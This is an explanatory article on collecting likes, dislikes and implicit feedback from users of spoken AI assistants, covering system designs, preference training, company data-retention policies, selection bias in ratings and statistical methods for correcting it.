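# Likes and dislikes from users as a preference signal for aligning spoken assistants

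## What spoken assistants are and how preferences train them

A spoken assistant is an AI system that a person talks to and that answers aloud, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT. AI products commonly let users mark a reply or a whole conversation with a like or a dislike (a thumbs-up or thumbs-down). Developers use these marks to learn which replies people want and, in some cases, to train the assistant to give more of them. How much developers can learn from a mark depends partly on how the assistant works, because some designs discard the tone and timing of a conversation before composing the answer.

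### Cascaded, speech-to-speech and full-duplex systems

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a language model of the kind behind text chatbots writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. Most deployed systems still work this way, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026), a paper that proposes a more responsive version of the design. The design is attractive because it can use any good text model.

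Converting speech to text for the model loses whatever a transcript leaves out. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, gives the example of a user who says that their phone won't turn on. If the user sounds sad, the assistant should offer sympathy and advice about repairs, but if they sound cheerful, they may be looking forward to a new phone. The transcript is the same in both cases. The reply has a similar problem, because the text model passes only words to the synthesiser, which supplies its own tone. Developers have partly addressed these problems, for instance by giving the text model information about the speaker's emotion, or by having it add tags such as "cheerful" or "fast" for the synthesiser. Such tags are a coarse substitute for prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm, loudness and emphasis of speech.

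A cascade also handles timing poorly, because it has to decide when the user has finished and traditionally does so by detecting silence. In *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the usual threshold at about 300 milliseconds. They think this worked acceptably for simple commands and badly for everything else. People often pause for longer than that mid-sentence. Uberti and Malkani, engineers of OpenAI's latest voice system, explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that ending the turn too soon cuts the user off, while ending it too late makes the assistant feel sluggish. In both cases, the text model receives a finished turn with no record of the pause, unless the developer logs timestamps separately.

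A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without converting everything to text. Typically, an encoder splits the sound into short frames and turns each frame into a few numbers, or tokens, which a language model can predict much as it predicts words. The encoder determines whether prosody is preserved. The early encoders from 2020 and 2021 that Lu and colleagues describe preserved what the speaker said but lost prosody and the speaker's identity. The audio codecs that came next reproduced the sound faithfully, but language models trained on their tokens learned acoustic detail before meaning and were worse at language as a result. Newer encoders put the meaning into one token per frame and the sound of the voice into the others. A model built on these can in principle detect a worried tone and answer in a gentle one, if it has been trained to.

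Processing audio directly does not by itself fix the timing of an assistant's replies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, the company's earlier audio models still worked in discrete turns and relied on silence to detect when a turn had ended, so a brief pause or a background noise could make the assistant talk over the user.

A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, so turns can overlap. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source example, Moshi, which runs on three parallel streams: the user's audio, the model's own audio, and a text track of the words the model is speaking. Every 80 milliseconds, the model takes in a new slice of the user's audio and produces a slice of its own, which may be speech or silence. No separate component has to decide when the user's turn is over. Pauses, overlaps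 and murmurs of "mm-hm" all reach the model as input, and it can learn to treat them differently.

This design has moved quickly into products. OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, as Sweezy reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (2026). Alibaba announced its own full-duplex model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, on 30 November. In tests described in 凤凰网科技's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model took its turn in 99% of smooth handovers and kept speaking in 97% of cases where the user only murmured agreement.

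A system can be both cascaded and full-duplex, because "cascaded" describes how its components are connected and "full-duplex" describes how it handles timing. *DuplexCascade*, for example, splits the user's speech into small chunks, and its text model can respond to each one. This recovers much of the timing, but the model still receives the user's words as text. Lu and colleagues warn that more than a dozen recent systems are presented as full-duplex despite having substantially different abilities, so the label alone doesn't reliably show what a given assistant can detect.

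### How judgments become training

Nobody has a formula that separates good replies from bad ones in open-ended conversation, but people can usually tell the difference. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says a core reason training on human judgments works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Preference-based alignment uses such judgments to change a model's behaviour. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

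Preference training starts with a language model that can already produce fluent replies. The model generates two or more replies to the same request, and people mark one as better, which yields a preference pair. Developers use many of these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies to a request so that preferred replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. The original model then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers also keep an earlier copy of the model as a reference so that the new version does not stray too far from it as scores rise (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference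 pairs.

The reward model scores replies in place of the people whose judgments it was trained on. A limited number of judgments can therefore influence far more replies, and any quirk in those judgments affects just as many.

Wu and colleagues point out that developers of a cascaded system can do all of this in text, by aligning the model in the middle. This is convenient, but it trains only the wording. A speech-to-speech model also needs judgments of sound. Either people have to listen to its attempts, which is slow and expensive, or a recogniser has to transcribe them, which discards the sound. Perhaps for that reason, researchers were slow to apply the method to speech, and in 2024 Winata and colleagues knew of only a handful of studies that had done so.

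### Ratings, choices and behaviour

In a hypothetical exchange, a woman hurrying out of her house asks her spoken assistant in a strained voice when the last train to Leeds leaves, "because my sister's just", and pauses to find the words. The assistant mistakes the pause for the end of her turn and starts to answer that the last train leaves at 11:05 p.m., while she is still saying "gone into hospital". The time is correct, but the assistant sounds like a platform announcement, and she presses the thumbs-down.

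Her dislike is an absolute judgment of a single reply. It records that the reply fell short of whatever standard she had in mind, but there is no second reply to show what would have met it. Such ratings take little effort to give, and a few of them can separate clearly good replies from clearly bad ones. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, a study of how to pick the best items from a large pool, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) say that ratings are inefficient at separating close contenders and that a thumbs-up can mean different things coming from different people. Another traveller, glad to have the time at all, might have liked the same reply.

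A choice between two replies is relative. Suppose an assistant offers a user two recordings of the same sentence, one flat and one gentle, and she picks the gentle one. Because the words and the moment of delivery match, her choice points to the tone, which a dislike alone could not isolate. But she has only preferred one reply to the other, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong. Goldberger and Rudi observe that comparisons also carry no information about the average level of quality. If every reply became worse by the same amount, their order would not change, so paired choices would not reveal the decline, while ratings of single replies might well drop.

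Evidence from text suggests that developers can't reliably convert ratings into choices by treating a liked reply as the winner over a disliked one. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored replies from 1 to 7, singly in one condition and side by side in another. When the researchers turned both sets of scores into rankings, the rankings disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. Because the scale was the same in both conditions, the researchers attribute the disagreement to annotators attending to different qualities when they can see a rival reply. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models acting as judges, reports that comparison amplifies subtle differences in tone or style, which it considers often unimportant. Tone may matter much more in a spoken reply, but amplifying these differences would still be a concern.

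Users also give feedback without meaning to. The woman asking about the Leeds train talked over the answer, and if the recogniser had misheard "Leeds" she would probably have asked again. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists signs of dissatisfaction that a voice assistant's developers can look for: users stop the assistant, interrupt it while it is speaking, abandon the conversation, open the next turn with "no" or "I said", or rephrase the request. These signals are plentiful because users don't have to press a button to give them. In text chat, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found such feedback in more than half of user messages at the later turns of longer conversations.

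Repeated requests are harder to interpret. Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017), in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, took 1,000 pairs of similar requests from the logs of a Japanese assistant, most of them spoken, and had an expert developer label the cause of each repetition. Speech recognition errors explained 31.7% of them. In another 38.7%, nothing had gone wrong, as when someone asks the assistant to turn the Wi-Fi on and then to turn it off. The absence of a second attempt doesn't reliably indicate success either. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study of people using Alexa at home, participants did not try again after 108 of the 346 errors. In a few cases, they responded to a wrong answer or action with "okay" or "hmm".

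It can be hard to tell from a user's next message whether a reply satisfied them. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could detect dissatisfaction from that message, using written ChatGPT conversations in which users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The best method scored 33.2%, on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%. The dataset was small, at 824 messages, but its examples show why the task is difficult. One user, unhappy with a draft, typed only "SHORTER", which means little without the request before it. Another abruptly changed the subject after a satisfactory reply, and the software mistook the change for displeasure. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues read through positive feedback and found users praising a model for going along with requests it should have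 refused.

Full-duplex models make interruptions harder to interpret. When an assistant could only take turns, a user who interrupted it probably wanted it to stop. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live lets users add details while it is talking and adjusts its answer to suit, so a user who talks over it may now just be cooperating. The woman in the Leeds example spoke over the assistant to finish her sentence, not to object.

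### The path of a rating

After hearing a reply, a user decides whether to rate it. Many people never do, so the rated replies may differ systematically from the rest, a distortion known as selection bias. When a user does rate a reply, the product stores the rating with some record of the exchange, which might include the audio, a transcript, timestamps or a mixture of these. The choice of record matters a great deal. When Wu and colleagues gathered conversations with Moshi for training, they transcribed the dialogues and discarded the users' audio. A plain transcript of the Leeds exchange would show a sensible question, a correct answer and a dislike, but it would omit the strained voice, the flat delivery and any sign that the two speakers talked over each other.

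Developers then use the record to train a later version of the assistant or to compare versions, though Lambert writes that the practice varies by application. The correct time of the last train to Leeds becomes an example of a bad reply in training, or counts against the version that gave it in an evaluation.

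## How likes and dislikes are collected from people who are speaking

A like or dislike button suits someone reading a reply on a screen, but people often talk to an assistant because they are busy with something else. In its help page *Use voice mode*, Anthropic suggests talking to Claude while commuting, exercising or doing chores. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* covers use in a car and with the phone locked. Some developers have therefore asked users to give a verdict aloud, and others have tried to infer one from how users talk. These methods differ in who can answer and when, and a verdict may apply to a single reply or to several minutes of conversation.

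### Buttons on a screen

ChatGPT's voice feature runs inside an ordinary chat. In its Live mode, each reply appears as text while the assistant speaks it, and a transcript stays in the chat afterwards. If a product puts its usual thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside such text, a user can press one during the conversation or later.

Users can rate one specific reply with a single tap on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. During the conversation, though, they have to look at the screen and find the right reply while the assistant may already be saying something else. OpenAI tells drivers to avoid interacting with their device while the car is moving. A user who waits until after the conversation has more time, but has only the text and must remember how the reply sounded. On a smart speaker with no screen, the user would have to open an app on another device.

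### Asking after a reply

In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe a version of Amazon's Alexa that sometimes asked "Did I answer your question?" after a reply. In their example, a user asks when it will stop raining in New York, Alexa gives the forecast and asks the question, and the user says yes. This feedback applies to one reply, arrives within seconds and needs neither a screen nor a free hand, but collecting it adds an exchange that the user did not ask for.

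Amazon already had trained annotators judging logged exchanges, but they could not cover the tens of thousands of skills (voice apps) that outside developers had built for Alexa, and they had to guess what each user had wanted. Amazon could expect feedback from users to be more plentiful, and better informed because users know what they wanted. To limit annoyance, it asked users for feedback in only 0.01% of eligible exchanges, and only for 43 types of request. It still collected 1.3 million responses, which the researchers used alongside 500,000 annotated exchanges.

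To check the quality of the responses, annotators judged 7,447 of the exchanges. In about 35% of these, the user had said neither yes nor no. The largest group of these users had said nothing, and most of them appeared to have been satisfied. The researchers kept only the 4,729 exchanges with a plain yes or no, and users and annotators agreed on 97.4% of them.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly everyone was satisfied. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the most that could remain:

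kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Park and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79, which by convention counts as substantial agreement. Together with the 97.4% agreement, it implies a chance agreement of about 88%, which would arise if users and annotators each gave a favourable verdict about 93% of the time. In that case, someone who answered "satisfied" every time without listening would have been right about 93% of the time.

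Users reported so much satisfaction partly because Alexa did not ask some of the people most likely to be unhappy. It did not ask for feedback when a user interrupted and told it to stop, because a follow-up question would have been unnatural. Park and colleagues say such interruptions correlate strongly with dissatisfaction, and they acknowledge that leaving them out skewed the data towards satisfaction and helps explain the high agreement. Alexa also did not ask about requests it had failed to handle, where it apologised or did not respond.

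The researchers filled these gaps with a three-step procedure:

1. If the user gave a clear yes or no, the system accepts it.
2. If not, a model trained on other users' answers predicts what this user would have said. The system accepts the prediction if the request is of a suitable type and the model's confidence is high enough.
3. In all remaining cases, a second model, trained on the annotators' judgments, makes the decision.

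Both models use the words of the exchange and the turns around it, so they can detect signs such as the user rephrasing a request or interrupting the assistant. The researchers removed Alexa's question and the user's answer from the first model's data because the model would otherwise have learned to rely on the word "yes".

The system was mainly meant to find dissatisfying exchanges. The model trained on annotators' judgments found 46.6% of them when used alone, and the full procedure found 59.9%. Precision, the share of flagged exchanges that really were dissatisfying, rose from 77.2% to 80.6%. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, rose from 0.581 to 0.687, a relative gain of 18.3%.

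Users' direct answers were useful mainly as training data for a model that predicted what other users would have said. Without that model, adding the answers at a rate of one question per 10,000 exchanges only raised the F1 score from 0.5807 to 0.5808. In a simulation where users answered for 10% of eligible exchanges, the answers alone raised it to 0.620, but a real assistant would have to question people a thousand times as often to match that.

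The test may make the procedure look somewhat better than it is. For eligible requests, the researchers treated users' own answers as correct, which favours a model trained on such answers. This is defensible if users are the best judges of their own satisfaction. Even with this advantage, the procedure missed four in ten of the dissatisfying exchanges.

### Rating the whole conversation

Asking for a rating once, at the end of a conversation, avoids interrupting it. Amazon did this in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Alexa users. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) used data from the 2017 round, where Alexa asked users to rate from 1 to 5 how keen they were to talk to the same chatbot again. In more than half of the conversations, the user left without giving a score.

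The team had ratings for over 100,000 conversations containing nearly three million turns, so each rating covered almost 30 turns on average. A score of 2 does not show which of those turns went wrong. To train a model that chooses between possible replies, the team gave every turn the score of its whole conversation. They hoped that, over enough conversations, good replies would appear mostly in the good ones.

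The ratings were also noisy, and some clearly bad conversations got high scores. The team searched the transcripts for spoken praise and complaints and found very little relationship with the ratings, though they had expected some. A conversation's rating had a correlation of 0.11 with the number of turns containing praise and 0.04 with the number containing complaints, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The rating's correlation with the length of the conversation was also only 0.11.

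Conversation length correlated much more strongly with praise (0.67), so the team tried using length in place of ratings, which let them train on every conversation, including the unrated ones. But longer conversations have more room for remarks of any kind, and length also correlated with the number of complaints (0.49). The 0.67 correlation is therefore weak evidence that people talk longer when they are enjoying themselves.

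To test the models, the team collected 24,982 replies that users had praised aloud with remarks such as "that's pretty cool" or "gee thanks", and paired each with a random reply from elsewhere in the data. With equal amounts of training data, the model trained on ratings picked the praised reply 84.7% of the time and the one trained on length 82.4%. With more data, the model trained on length reached 87%. Most random replies have nothing to do with the conversation and are easy to reject, so the test does not show that either model could tell a good reply from a relevant but disappointing one.

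Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein (2019), in *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, worked with conversations from the 2018 round and were more sceptical of length. They argue that measures such as conversation depth do not directly correspond to how satisfied the user is at a given moment. In their example, a chat about travel goes well until the speech recogniser mishears "Brad Pitt" and the bot recommends a bakery, and the conversation never recovers. A single low rating at the end would count against the travel chat as much as the bakery recommendation. They instead propose a model that estimates satisfaction after every turn, using signs such as repeated words, changes of topic and the sentiment of what the user says.

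### Signals that need no question

Developers can often tie behavioural signals, such as an interruption or a rephrased request, to a particular moment in the conversation. Some signals depend on the task. Park and colleagues mention that a music service may count 30 seconds of playback as a success, and a navigation app may count it as a success if the driver keeps the route for 15 seconds. Other signals are specific to speech, most obviously barge-in, when the user interrupts the assistant by talking over it.

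The woman in the Leeds example interrupted only to finish her sentence, and the companies' advice to users suggests other reasons for interrupting. Anthropic advises people to start talking if Claude is going in the wrong direction, and a developer could reasonably read such an interruption as a correction. But it gives the same advice to people whom Claude has cut off, when the timing was wrong but the content of the reply may have been fine. Sometimes nobody has interrupted. OpenAI warns that background noise or another person's voice can make ChatGPT stop speaking, and that it may respond when people are talking to one another. A log that recorded only "reply interrupted" would not distinguish between these cases.

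Tone of voice might help to tell likes from dislikes. In *Beyond Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's speech changes when an assistant serves them badly. Each of 49 participants talked to three assistants, doing tasks such as planning a weekend in Rome or making up a story together. One assistant was warm and clear, with no added delay. Another was flat, with background noise and a delay of 4.5 seconds. The worst was irritable, took nine seconds to reply, and had a noisy voice that kept dropping out. After each conversation, the researchers used a questionnaire to class the experience as positive, neutral or negative.

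People spoke more quietly during negative experiences than during positive ones, and their pitch and loudness varied more. Their voices were also rougher and breathier. The conversations lasted longer, and users spoke for a smaller share of the time. The researchers attribute this to hesitation and repeated attempts, although a nine-second wait before every reply may account for some of it.

Some features changed reliably, but the differences were small, with the quality of the experience explaining roughly 3% to 8% of the variation between recordings. Individual features correlated only weakly with satisfaction (around −0.25 at most), and none of these correlations remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of features tested.

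Models that combined many features did better, and the best two classified about 76% of recordings correctly, compared with about a third expected from guessing. That is promising, but the assistants differed far more than two versions of a commercial product would. Each participant also contributed three recordings, and the researchers do not report testing the models only on people absent from the training data, so accuracy with unfamiliar voices could be lower. The result also does not apply to single replies, because participants judged each conversation as a whole. Ma and colleagues recommend comparing a user's voice with that user's earlier speech, because people's normal voices differ so much.

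### What companies keep when someone rates a voice conversation

A user who rates one reply usually gives the company more than that reply. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user rates a reply from Claude, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The companies are less clear about whether a spoken "conversation" includes the audio.

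OpenAI keeps audio from ChatGPT's Live and Advanced voice modes for 30 days, alongside the transcript. In Standard mode, which transcribes speech before answering, it deletes the audio after transcription unless the user has chosen to share recordings for training. In every mode, it trains on audio only if the user has chosen to share it. It does not say whether giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down changes this. A rating probably lets OpenAI use the transcript but doesn't change how it handles the audio, so a developer investigating a dislike two months later would usually have only text.

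Among current policies, Google's policy for Gemini is the clearest case in which a like or dislike can also give the company the audio. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company by default does not use audio from Gemini Live, its spoken mode, to improve its services unless a user sends feedback. If the user has turned off the setting that saves their activity, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats with the feedback. Trained staff review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years.

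Anthropic says it saves text transcripts of voice conversations with Claude, but it does not say on its voice mode page what happens to the audio. Dictation is a separate feature that turns speech into a typed prompt. Anthropic deletes dictation recordings after converting them to text and does not train on the user's voice, according to its *What personal data is collected when using dictation*. That policy may not apply to voice mode.

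Amazon can keep recordings and transcripts of what people say to Alexa, and users can delete them, according to its *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. In the UK, if a user chooses not to have recordings saved, Amazon still keeps the text for 30 days, according to its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. It is unclear what a rating adds to these records in Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant.

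A company can store a rating together with the recording it refers to. In 2025, the French company Mistral put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath the transcripts of users' voice messages in its assistant, Le Chat. Pressing either one sent the company both the recording and the transcript, according to Mistral AI's *Are my voice messages private?*. Users were rating the transcription, not the assistant's reply, and nobody could have checked its accuracy without the recording. Mistral has since changed its policy and may now train on recordings from its free and individual plans unless the user opts out, according to Mistral AI's *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?*.

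A rated reply needs the audio of the user's request because the transcript can hide a recognition error. In one example from Choi and colleagues, a recogniser transcribed the car brand "Aston Martin", spoken in a foreign accent, as "Ask Tony Martin". If a user asked about the car, got an answer about a man called Tony and pressed the thumbs-down, the transcript would show a reply that fitted the request. A developer who trained on that rating would penalise the text model for the recogniser's mistake.

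Transcripts are least reliable when a conversation is going badly. OpenAI warns that its transcripts may not match what the user or the assistant said, especially when speech overlaps, the room is noisy or the conversation moves quickly. An assistant is also likely to interrupt or mishear someone in those conditions. Praise can be ambiguous in a transcript too. Shalyminov and colleagues counted "Gee thanks" as approval, but it can be sincere or sarcastic, and often only the tone makes clear which.

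A transcript can lose just as much from the assistant's side of the conversation. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one participant complained of "weird traffic background noise that wouldn't stop", and another said that the assistant seemed to stutter and mispronounced its words. A transcript of the reply would show none of these faults, and if a developer synthesised the reply again from the original text, the new audio wouldn't have them either. A recording made on the company's servers might also miss faults, because a poor internet connection can make speech choppy after it leaves the servers.

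## Which replies get rated and which failures go unreported

Users rate very few of the replies they receive. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of an assistant for software developers, 372 people rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) puts the rate below 2% for reports written by AI research tools. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 dislikes in about 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on roughly 0.1% of its messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). These figures come from text chat. Rates could be even lower in speech, where a user may have to pick up a phone to find the button.

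Users choose which replies to rate, so selection bias can make even a large number of ratings misleading. A few hundred ratings would be enough for many purposes if they came from a random sample of replies.

### How selection bias distorts the share of likes

The propensity of a reply is the probability that it receives any rating. Suppose that a share q of replies satisfy the user, that satisfied users give a rating with probability a, and that dissatisfied users give one with probability b. If everyone who rates does so honestly, then

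share of likes among ratings = q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b)

Unless everyone is satisfied or nobody is, this equals q only when a and b are the same. The distortion is easier to see as a ratio:

likes / dislikes = (satisfied / dissatisfied) × (a / b)

If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to give a rating, there will be ten times too few likes for every dislike.

In an invented example, an assistant gives 100,000 replies. Of these, 90,000 are good, and users like 0.1% of them, or 90 replies. Another 2,000 contain a fault that the user notices at once, such as an interruption, and users dislike 4% of them, or 80 replies. The other 8,000 contain an error that most users miss, such as a plausible but false claim, and users dislike only 0.25% of them, or 20 replies.

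Although 90% of the replies were good, only 47% of the 190 ratings the developer sees are likes, because users rated 1% of the bad replies but only 0.1% of the good ones. If the developer had instead checked 190 replies chosen at random, the share of good replies in that sample would usually have been within about four points of 90%.

Dislikes also misrepresent how common each kind of failure is. Salient failures account for 80% of the dislikes but only 20% of the failures, because users are 16 times as likely to report a salient failure as an unnoticed error. A developer who used the share of likes to decide what to fix would choose badly. Halving the salient failures would raise that share from 47% to 60%, while halving the unnoticed errors would raise it only to 51%, despite repairing four times as many replies.

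### What prompts a rating

Some of the variation in how often replies get rated has little to do with their quality. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. Users rarely reacted positively when the chatbot refused a request, even if refusing was right. A useful answer about a tax form might please someone as much as a kind remark and still get no heart.

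The failures users complain about may also differ from the failures that occur. Hong and colleagues had a language model label what was wrong with 1,000 replies that had drawn negative feedback, and people then checked the categories. The main fault was wordiness or repetition in 34.3% of the replies and factual error in 11.0%. The assistant may have made few factual errors, or it may have made many that users did not notice. It is unclear which, because nobody counted the errors in replies that drew no complaint.

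Speech probably widens the gap between reported and unreported failures. Listeners easily notice an interruption, a long silence or an answer to a question they didn't ask, but a false statement takes only a second or two to say, and they can't look back at it while the next sentence is playing. This is an inference from how listening works, since none of these studies compared how often people report the same errors in speech and in text.

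The effect may not be large. Readers miss false facts too, and some voice products show a transcript that a suspicious user can reread. Some recognition errors are also hard to notice. If the recogniser drops the word "tomorrow" from a question about the last train, and the assistant answers only "11:05 p.m.", the user has no reason to suspect a mistake.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Many accounts of user feedback assume that unhappy users are more likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, include this assumption in their definition of the problem. They cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of replies were good, when the true figure was supposedly 83%. But the 83% is an estimate made by correcting the ratings, so it is weak evidence of how large the bias was.

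*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude, reports that 75.7% of ratings were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. These shares alone can't show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users were more likely to give a rating, because that depends on how many replies satisfied people. At 75% likes, there are three likes for every dislike. If 95% of replies satisfied people, there were 19 satisfactory replies for every unsatisfactory one, and dissatisfied users were about six times as likely to give a rating. If only 60% did, satisfied users were twice as likely to give one. *Who's in Charge?* also warns that people who rate are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may not be typical.

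Some ways of collecting ratings favour satisfied users because dissatisfied ones have already left. Alexa, for instance, didn't ask its follow-up question if people had told it to stop. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints in text chat and found that over 83% of the interactions ended straight after the assistant responded poorly to the complaint. They don't report how often conversations end after a good response, so it is unclear how much of this was due to annoyance. Han and colleagues found that new users with a higher rate of thumbs-down on their first day were less likely to be using Meta's assistant in the second week, and any who leave for good can't rate later versions.

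The invented assistant shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose it asks "Did that help?" at the end of every exchange, but 1,500 of the 2,000 users who met a salient failure have already left. Suppose also that everyone who received an unnoticed error says yes, and that all the remaining users are equally likely to answer. Then 98,000 users would be inclined to say yes and 500 to say no, for a satisfaction rate of 99.5%. The same replies, 90% of which were good, would score 47% with buttons.

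### Inverse propensity weighting

If developers knew the propensity of each rated reply, they could undo the distortion. Inverse propensity weighting counts each rating as 1/p replies, where p is the propensity. A like on a reply that had a one in 1,000 chance of getting a rating stands for 1,000 similar replies, most of which went unrated. With N replies in total, the estimate is

estimated share of good replies = (1 / N) × (sum of 1/p over all liked replies)

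For the invented assistant, this gives:

| Kind of reply | Ratings | Propensity | Weight per rating | Replies represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 likes | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Salient failure | 80 dislikes | 4% | 25 | 2,000 |
| Unnoticed error | 20 dislikes | 0.25% | 400 | 8,000 |

The weighted likes represent 90,000 of the 100,000 replies, which gives the correct estimate of 90%. The weights also restore the mix of failures, with four unnoticed errors for every salient one.

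The calculation works here because the example supplies the propensities. Real developers have to estimate them, and small errors can change the result a lot. If a developer believed that users liked 0.12% of good replies instead of 0.1%, each like would stand for about 833 replies and the estimate would fall to 75%. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019), a paper on recommender systems, calls accurate propensities critical to such methods.

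The same paper lists high variance as an unsolved problem. Rare ratings carry large weights, so chance differences in their number change the estimate a lot. Another 100,000 replies of the same quality could easily produce 80 likes or 100, which would make the estimate 80% or 100%, even with perfect propensities.

Weighting also requires what researchers call unconfoundedness, which means that once the developer has accounted for everything in the log, whether a user rates a reply must be unrelated to whether the reply was good. A voice assistant used in cars could easily break this condition, because road noise makes the recogniser fail more often and drivers can't safely press a button. If the log does not record that the user was driving, the developer will overestimate the chance that these replies get rated and give too little weight to the few ratings they receive. *Balancing Unobserved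 Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) proves that weighting gives a biased answer when such a hidden cause exists.

### Asking users at random

Developers can avoid guessing some of these probabilities by choosing which replies to ask about. If an assistant picks one reply in 100 at random and asks whether it helped, every reply has the same known chance of being picked. Even a small random sample can help correct a larger biased one if it is used carefully. The 2023 paper shows that using unbiased ratings only to tune a propensity model does not remove the bias from a hidden cause. Its method instead uses the unbiased ratings directly when training the model that predicts ratings.

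Even when an app chooses at random when to ask for a rating, the answers are not a random sample, because people can ignore the question. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a short-video app that shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" under the video on about 0.5% of views. Users can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain with one tap, without stopping the video, but fewer than 2% of those who see the question answer it. That comes to at most one response per 10,000 views, and the people who respond may not be typical users.

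The app also waits to ask its question until someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the answer reflects a real viewing experience. But people who swipe away after two seconds never see the question, and many of them presumably disliked the video.

Even if every user responded, the ratings would reflect only what users noticed. If the invented assistant asked about 1,000 random replies and everyone answered honestly, about 20 people would report a noticeable failure. About 80 others would have received an error, but nearly all of them would say the reply had helped. The satisfaction rate would be roughly 98%, which could be accurate as a measure of satisfaction but would overstate the share of good replies by eight points.

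### Modelling who responds

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, tried to correct ratings without asking anyone for more information. Their method sorts conversations into topics and estimates, for each topic, how good the replies are and how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. The model is hierarchical, so its estimates for topics with few ratings also draw on data from other topics. It is also Bayesian, so it starts with assumptions about likely values and updates them with the data. The method then averages the estimates across topics, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations rather than its share of rated ones.

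The central difficulty is that the ratings supply too little information. For each topic, developers can observe two quantities:

likes per reply = q × a

dislikes per reply = (1 − q) × b

There are three unknowns, q, a and b, and only two equations, so many combinations fit equally well. In the invented example, users liked 0.09% of all replies and disliked 0.1%. These rates fit the truth, which is that 90% of replies were good and dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to respond. They would fit equally well if 47% of replies were good and everyone was equally likely to respond, or if 20% were good, satisfied users had a 0.45% chance of responding and dissatisfied users had a 0.125% chance. More ratings of the same kind would make the two observed rates more precise but would not help to choose between these explanations.

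To test their method, Morandi and Viswanathan used 20,000 written replies that GPT-4 had already scored, and counted the 62.5% that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good. They then hid the scores and simulated users, making dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond, depending on the topic. They kept only the 10,232 replies that fit clearly into a topic.

| Method | Estimated share of good replies | Error |
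|---|---|---|
| Plain share of likes | 26.2% | 36.3 points |
| Inverse propensity weighting by topic | 37.9% | 24.6 points |
| Hierarchical model assuming equal response rates within a topic | 36.4% | 26.1 points |
| Hierarchical model with weak assumptions about response rates | 30.0% | 32.5 points |
| Hierarchical model with informed assumptions about response rates | 54.8% | 7.7 points |

Weighting performed poorly because it used a single response rate for each topic. This corrected for differences in response rates between topics, but not for dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic. The successful model started from the informed assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with generous margins on both figures. It made no such assumption about the quality of the replies.

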